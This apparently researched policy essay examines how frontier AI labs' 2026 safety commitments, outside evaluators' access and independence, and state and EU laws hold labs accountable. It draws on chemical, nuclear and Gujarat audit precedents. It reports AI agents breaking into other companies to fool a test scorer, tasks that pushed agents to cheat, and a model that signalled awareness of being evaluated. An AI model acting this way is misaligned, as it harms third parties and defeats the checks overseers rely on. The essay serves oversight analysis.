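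Wang and colleagues had advised governments to make future commitments precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The accord does poorly on all three. The companies promised to "empower an internal team", according to the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The 2023 promise about trust and safety teams used nearly the same verb, and Wang and colleagues called that wording exceptionally broad and hard to judge. The same four steps apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to labs whose agents have attacked other companies. None of the steps requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

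The December deadlines make the accord only slightly easier to check. On January 1, anyone will be able to see whether all six companies have named an auditor, if they announce it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies would hire the auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading every agent's logs to reviewing a policy once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI can meet the commitment to form an internal team without doing anything new, since each already has several. The commitment demands more of xAI, now part of SpaceX, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

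An earlier agreement from the same summer is even harder to judge. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to let the government review frontier models under a voluntary framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration had no plans to publish the framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers. Outsiders can't treat compliance with a secret promise as evidence, even though there may be good security reasons to keep some thresholds secret.

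### Policies for show

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They observed that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because other people expect a respectable organisation to have them. A school needs certified teachers and a hospital needs committees, whether or not these improve the teaching or the medicine. When the official procedures get in the way of the work, staff keep them on paper and do the work another way. Managers then avoid inspecting too closely, because that would expose the difference.

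Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The executives who sign the policy may believe in it, and the engineers who work around it may think they are helping the company meet its goals. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's summary of the article, the concerns went unheeded and executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. OpenAI had a detailed framework at the time, but if the account is right, the framework had little influence on that decision.

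The theory also predicts that companies will follow a policy more closely when outsiders inspect the work itself than when they inspect only the policy. Every scorecard described above assesses mainly policies and public statements, so a company can get a better grade by writing a better document. Stelling and colleagues even suggest how to improve each document.

### Chemicals, air pollution and nuclear power

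The best-known test of whether companies keep promises without penalties is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's trade association set it up after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 the association required its members to accept codes of conduct on pollution, safety and openness, but it set no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

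Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster, and if anything they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, because a bad company can join the programme and share its good reputation without changing anything.

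Companies chose whether to join, so some unmeasured difference between members and non-members might explain part of the result. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences and still found that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But the same two economists found that the programme cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. A possible explanation is that an explosion immediately harms the company's own workers, equipment and production, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that carries over to AI, voluntary schemes should do more to prevent embarrassing break-ins than to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people or appear years later.

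Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines when such promises lead to real changes, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Under a government programme, a plant could get lower penalties by reporting its own violations, and could also commit to policing itself. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

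The first of these findings counts against the accord, because the administration offered it instead of new federal rules. The finding about threats is harder to apply. The six companies signed while Congress, several states and the European Union were considering how to regulate them, but no regulator had threatened to penalize them for not signing. The finding about poor records suggests paying most attention to the companies with the worst records of keeping earlier promises.

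Nuclear power is the usual example of success. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, a team of its inspectors and experienced staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades the plant. The institute shares all the grades with the companies' chief executives as a group, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums.

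Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had made reactors much safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to know how much of this decline the institute caused, because the federal regulator became stricter over the same period and every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison.

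Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute needed the regulator. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the government shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant no longer earning money, the institute pressed the owner's board to replace its management, and the company's leaders left the following year.

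### Which conditions hold for AI

The two industries differ in ways that probably explain much of the difference in results:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts inspect the work itself | Regularly | Rarely | Sometimes, on terms the lab agrees |
| Someone can punish a company that falls short | Yes, the insurer and a federal regulator | Not for breaking the codes | Mostly only where a state or the EU has made the promise law |
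| One company's disaster hurts the rest | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Members rarely compete for customers | Yes, at first | No | No |
| Outsiders or peers can measure results | Yes, for example by unplanned shutdowns | Yes, by reported emissions | No agreed measure |

It helps that there are only a few AI labs, because they can watch one another more easily than hundreds of companies could. They also share some of the blame for each other's failures. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and incidents at only some of the six signatories led to an accord that bound them all. But in 1979 every reactor owner believed that another accident anywhere might close the whole industry, whereas an AI lab whose competitor has an accident may expect to gain customers as well as face tighter rules.

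Competition is the largest obstacle. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they founded their institute, so they lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers see their mistakes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but acknowledged that oil companies, unlike nuclear operators, compete and guard their technology. AI labs also compete and guard their technology. A Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn a lot that had nothing to do with safety, so labs would probably need reviewers who work for none of them.

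The missing measure would be easier to supply. Labs could agree to count unauthorised actions by their agents per million hours of use, as operators count shutdowns, and let somebody audit the count. A lab that searched its logs more carefully would find more incidents and at first look worse, so the auditor would also have to test how many planted incidents each lab's monitors caught. The companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly and set standards, and they could use those meetings to arrange this.

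Even if AI labs closely copied the nuclear scheme, the public would learn little about their safety. The institute keeps its grades and reports confidential because operators speak more frankly when their answers won't be published. Americans who live near a reactor can accept this because a government regulator with its own inspectors publishes its findings. If AI labs reviewed one another in private, their models might become safer, but outsiders would still depend on the labs to tell them so.

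## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Labs that want people to believe their safety claims increasingly invite outsiders to check them. METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic for years, and after the break-ins of 2026 both companies agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. But each lab chooses its evaluators and may not invite back those who annoy it.

Seven questions help to show how much an outside review can prove:

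1. Who chose the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who decides what the review covers?
4. What can the evaluator see?
5. Whom may the evaluator talk to?
6. Who can edit the report?
7. Will the evaluator need the lab's cooperation again?

A weakness in one aspect of an evaluator's independence can undo strengths in others. For example, an unpaid evaluator with full access is of little use to the public if the lab can delete the findings. Complete editorial freedom also helps little if the lab shows the evaluator only the tests that went well.

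### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good first case because the investigators published their terms. The investigators were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. On July 29, sixteen days after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let them in for two days. It later invited them back for two more two-day visits.

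OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in a post the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had encouraged their behavior. It was a fair question, and the answer helps OpenAI a little, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

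The list omitted three other topics from METR's post: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The review period includes the day in June when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, but none of the seven questions concerned decisions by OpenAI's employees. The omitted question about a wider pattern also came to look important nine days after the report came out, when other researchers revealed the agents' posts on the German wiki.

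The investigators' access improved after they pointed out gaps in what OpenAI had given them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that read the message board and did something other than attack. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators checked a random sample of messages against these transcripts and concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

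The evaluators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because they had only six days and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them, enough to read about four transcripts of that length.

METR took no fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. In this case the free use was worth about $400,000. The investigators could not have spent that on anything else, so it was less of a temptation than cash. But it left them dependent on OpenAI's goodwill, because OpenAI controlled how fast they could use the models. OpenAI at first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute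 and had raised this to 400 million by the third visit. A less cooperative company could have slowed the work severely while still granting every request.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, which might have helped outsiders understand why that model attacked anyone. However, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than if the cuts had not been disclosed.

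### The next invitation

In a footnote, Greenblatt and the METR researchers acknowledged that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outside investigators in after the next incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

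The evaluators' defence is believable. Their main finding about motive, that the agents wanted to fool the scorer, was worse for OpenAI than the company's own explanation. People protecting a client would probably have left that out or softened it. The admission is also to their credit, since nobody could have discovered it otherwise. But it affects how to read the report, because OpenAI's comments led to changes in "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" as well as corrections. Readers can therefore rely more on the report's counts and described events than on its warm language, such as the praise for the "excellent precedent" OpenAI had set.

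Refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent, because control over access gives a lab some of the same leverage. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without help from either company, since anyone can download them. It would need OpenAI's cooperation to assess an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator whose reputation, hiring and fundraising depend on seeing the newest models has a lot to lose if a lab cuts off access.

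Companies had similar control over what earlier reviews could publish. When METR assessed agents inside four companies in early 2026, it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The four competitors might not have taken part otherwise.

### Why work inside a lab?

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Evaluators now think these tests, usually done shortly before release, miss too much. One of these evaluators is Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers.

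Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the safeguards around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When Apollo asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in a test, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved less than earlier models, but Apollo had less confidence in the result because Argon so often mentioned being tested.

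Outside evaluators also have little time. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on two of them. Three days was too short to learn whether OpenAI's staff would act on a warning about the model.

Embedded assessors are meant to fill this gap. They are outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a lab with access to some internal systems. They can look at a model during training, read the records of what it has done for employees, and ask those employees about it.

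### What the two chief executives promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He said that, as a first step, Anthropic would give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic was under some pressure to respond, because one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned that week and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

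Sam Altman replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic's version included desks, badges, laptops and a right to publish. Altman did not give details of OpenAI's version, but a reader would reasonably have assumed it was much the same.

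### Anthropic's terms

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

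*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, is the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

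METR can report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can insist on redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

This is slightly less than Amodei promised, since a company that can require redactions has some editorial control. The first two categories are hard to object to, but the third could matter more. If a lab adopted a new architecture that made a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, the public would have a strong interest in knowing, but the lab could ask METR to leave out the explanation. METR could still protest publicly, and the attention this would attract makes it risky for Anthropic to require redactions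 for petty reasons.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. The assessment worried people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is some evidence that METR can publish things that cause Anthropic trouble. But a report that Anthropic's models make its engineers much faster is also good advertising. A report on something purely embarrassing, such as a break-in that staff had noticed and ignored, would be a better test of METR's independence.

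Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic is paying Accenture but not METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that one client's fee will not decide its future, but the partner who runs the Anthropic account may depend on that fee more than the firm does.

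### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with separate jobs:

- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, and would later test its monitors.
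- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, would study what goes on inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the assessment's conditions, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The table compares the answers to the seven questions for METR at Anthropic with those that OpenAI's assessors have published.

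| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | METR may assess risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI, which decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
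| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Selected models, tests and records |
| Whom may they talk to? | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Apollo may talk freely to pre-approved staff and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Who can edit the report? | Anthropic can require redactions in a few fixed categories | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
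| Will they need access again? | Yes | Yes; Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model of this kind. Greenblatt and the METR researchers could report on it in August, so the November terms are stricter in this respect than those OpenAI accepted during an emergency.

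Transluce will give the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This helps the committee, which has no known staff of its own. Transluce has also promised to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Under a further rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as the monitor's logs before it can publish this. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

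Such a rule is defensible, because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges. It probably does little harm to the study of technical facts, because logs exist, but it does more harm to the study of safety-team independence. When a manager talks a researcher out of an objection in an informal conversation, there are no logs, and the company is unlikely to attest that it happened.

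Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but they let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo could then publish a damning conclusion without the evidence for it, and OpenAI could dismiss it as unsupported.

### Critics, and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that exposed the wiki posts, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An assessor checking whether another warning had gone astray would want to read the messages between on-call staff and their managers, because a formal interview depends on the assessor already knowing what to ask.

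Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has an obvious grievance. He attributes his firing to his contact with METR, and the firing may also make his former colleagues warier of outside assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by NPR that the assessors were getting access to highly sensitive research tools and models, the ones that matter most for judging its safety claims.

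Some of this is fair. OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit anyone, and a defined task is easier to finish in six weeks than an open-ended one. METR's assignment also looks generous in places, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Ordinary employees at a secretive company can't open every file either. Mowshowitz was glad the assessments were happening and thought the four assessors were credible, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

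That conclusion seems right. Altman promised "employee-like access", and one of the four organisations he invited has said in writing that it doesn't have that access. OpenAI could still keep the promise later, and it has told Transluce that it intends to broaden access in 2027.

Goodfire is the assessor whose independence is hardest to judge. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it still gives the two companies ties beyond the assessment. Goodfire may do excellent work that makes OpenAI's models safer, but that work isn't an audit.

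### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks into the programme, Alex Meinke, head of research at the assessor Apollo, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training".

OpenAI had announced that Apollo would examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests did not bring out subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. One part of one model's training might provide evidence about the first claim for that model, but it could hardly show what other models had done while working for employees. Nightingale reached much the same view in a memo quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

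Mark Chen of OpenAI called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during talks. The word "initial" may explain part of the dispute, because OpenAI had said from the beginning that the assessment would have two stages. If OpenAI meant to start small and Apollo expected the full list of records on the first day, both could be describing the same offer. But OpenAI had promised models, training checkpoints, test results, intervention records and monitoring systems for the first stage alone, and it would be hard to provide all of that by giving access to only one part of one model's training.

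Apollo Research was careful to keep the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Without it, the public might have learned about the narrow scope four months later, in a footnote, or never. It also counts in Apollo's favour that it spoke up while it still wanted something from OpenAI, putting at risk a relationship that had included joint research.

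The complaint probably did not surprise Apollo's staff. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

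### Levels of access

Arguments like this one are hard to settle partly because "employee-like" has no agreed meaning. A receptionist and a chief scientist are both employees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a more exact vocabulary eight months before the two pledges. They separate what evaluators can do with the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels:

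| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
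| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The difference matters most when a model might be withholding an ability. An evaluator with AL1 access who is testing whether a model can write a dangerous computer virus can only keep asking in different ways. If the model refuses or does badly, it may lack the ability or be withholding it. With AL3 access, the evaluator can train the model to perform as well as it can and check its internal activity for signs of knowledge missing from its answers. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. More time and context should also reduce false alarms.

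Deeper access puts labs' trade secrets at risk. Someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and design. People who evaluate several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a reasonable worry about METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper suggests borrowing protections from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and a staff member to look after the evaluators. OpenAI's programme already has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

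The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate", and the three levels are meant to define it. Oddly, the code's phrase "best practice" corresponds to AL1, the lowest level.

Recent reviews don't match any single level. In the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt and the METR researchers could not even send requests to the main model, which is less access than AL1. But they read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which is far more information than AL1 implies. Transluce has six weeks, well over the 20 working days at the top of the paper's range, but only a selection of OpenAI's tests. A lab would therefore inform readers better by reporting access, information and time separately than by announcing a single level.

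The levels also leave out some of the seven questions, such as whether evaluators may interview staff and who can cut their report, because they were designed for testing what a model can do. A lab could offer AL3 access under a contract that forbade publication. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

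### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit can distort their reports, but the size of the distortion is hard to measure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, measures it in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor measured the factory's smoke and waste water and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

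The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory no longer had a choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers from a separate body returned to some of the factories soon afterwards, without warning, and took the same measurements again.
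- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The economists also had engineers measure pollution at factories under the old system, to check the auditors' reports there. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the legal limit, more than honest measurement would produce.

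Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest made most of the cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives to please the factory, not only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

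### What carries over to AI

That last result is the most useful one for judging AI evaluators, because the trial suggests that the terms of the work affect reports even when the people stay the same. The footnote in the Hugging Face report discloses a mild form of this effect. When critics question METR's or Apollo's independence, supporters often answer that the people there are honest and care about safety. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the terms of their work.

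A mild form of this problem would look very different from what happened in Gujarat, where auditors invented numbers in reports that few people outside a government office read. AI evaluators publish under their own names for an expert audience, and no evidence suggests that they make up results. They are more likely to soften a sentence, agree not to ask a question, or decide that a redaction isn't worth disputing. Repeating the tests, as a second team of engineers can remeasure a chimney's emissions, would not reveal these failures.

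Of the Gujarat measures, repeat measurements would transfer best to AI evaluations. A lab could keep a copy of each model that outsiders test, and a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests. This is in one way easier than in Gujarat, because a saved model, unlike smoke, doesn't change from day to day. The second evaluator could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the first had left for AI agents to review.

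A central fund to pay evaluators would be simple to arrange, with labs contributing in proportion to their revenue or computing power. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture itself. A fund would help less with METR and Transluce, which take no fees, although it could buy them the computing time that labs now provide at their own discretion.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, which had plenty of certified auditors who could all measure dust. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have different skills. SecureBio's biologists, for example, would be the wrong people to study deception. A fund or a public body could still choose among the few qualified candidates for each job, which would at least take the choice away from the lab.

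Two further differences limit how much any of this would achieve. First, Gujarat had a legal limit for dust, so an auditor's report was either right or wrong. Nobody has set a numerical limit on how often a model may deceive its developers, so evaluators must argue for their conclusions, and a lab can dispute them in good faith. Second, Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or shut it down, and factories presumably cut their pollution because they expected honest reports to have consequences. A truthful report on an AI lab goes to the public and perhaps to a board committee, either of which may do nothing.

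Factories in Gujarat also had to let the auditor in, whereas an AI lab that dislikes its evaluator can decline to renew the arrangement. Better ways of choosing or paying evaluators won't help if the lab refuses them access. A lab could give up some of this power by signing a multi-year contract that it can end early only for a security breach, and only if its board's safety committee agrees. Amodei used the word "permanent" in September. If Anthropic's contract with METR has a clause like that, publishing it would do the company little harm.

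## What can the law make labs disclose, and punish?

American labs can still refuse outside evaluators, but they must now publish some safety information. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a lab for a misleading statement about its safety framework. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The American laws mostly let each lab decide what is safe enough, but they require the lab to publish its decision and act on it.

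### How a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest rules are for those that also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including their danger thresholds, their use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models that only their own staff use. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which can be part of the system card.

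SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. The rule isn't limited to formal documents, so it should cover blog posts too. A lab isn't penalized for a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's sentence about sandboxed models is the kind of claim the rule covers, but the words "by default" would make it hard to prove false, and OpenAI could still argue that it had good reason to believe the claim.

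California officials see more than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment of their internal models, normally every three months. Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". These reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary that names no company.

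New York has moved its RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines by 90%. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Davis Polk reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will help enforce the law, which could be useful because the department already supervises banks.

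Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to check their compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft says that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must come out within 30 days. The public will get a regular outside report that a lab can't decline, but the lab still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

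The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a model off the market.

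| Law | Who must comply | What the public sees | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, a report with each new model, yearly incident summaries | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly developers above the same revenue threshold | Framework | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
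| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly developers above the same revenue threshold | Framework, a report with each new model, redacted audit reports from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | A summary of the training data, and in some cases of the framework | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

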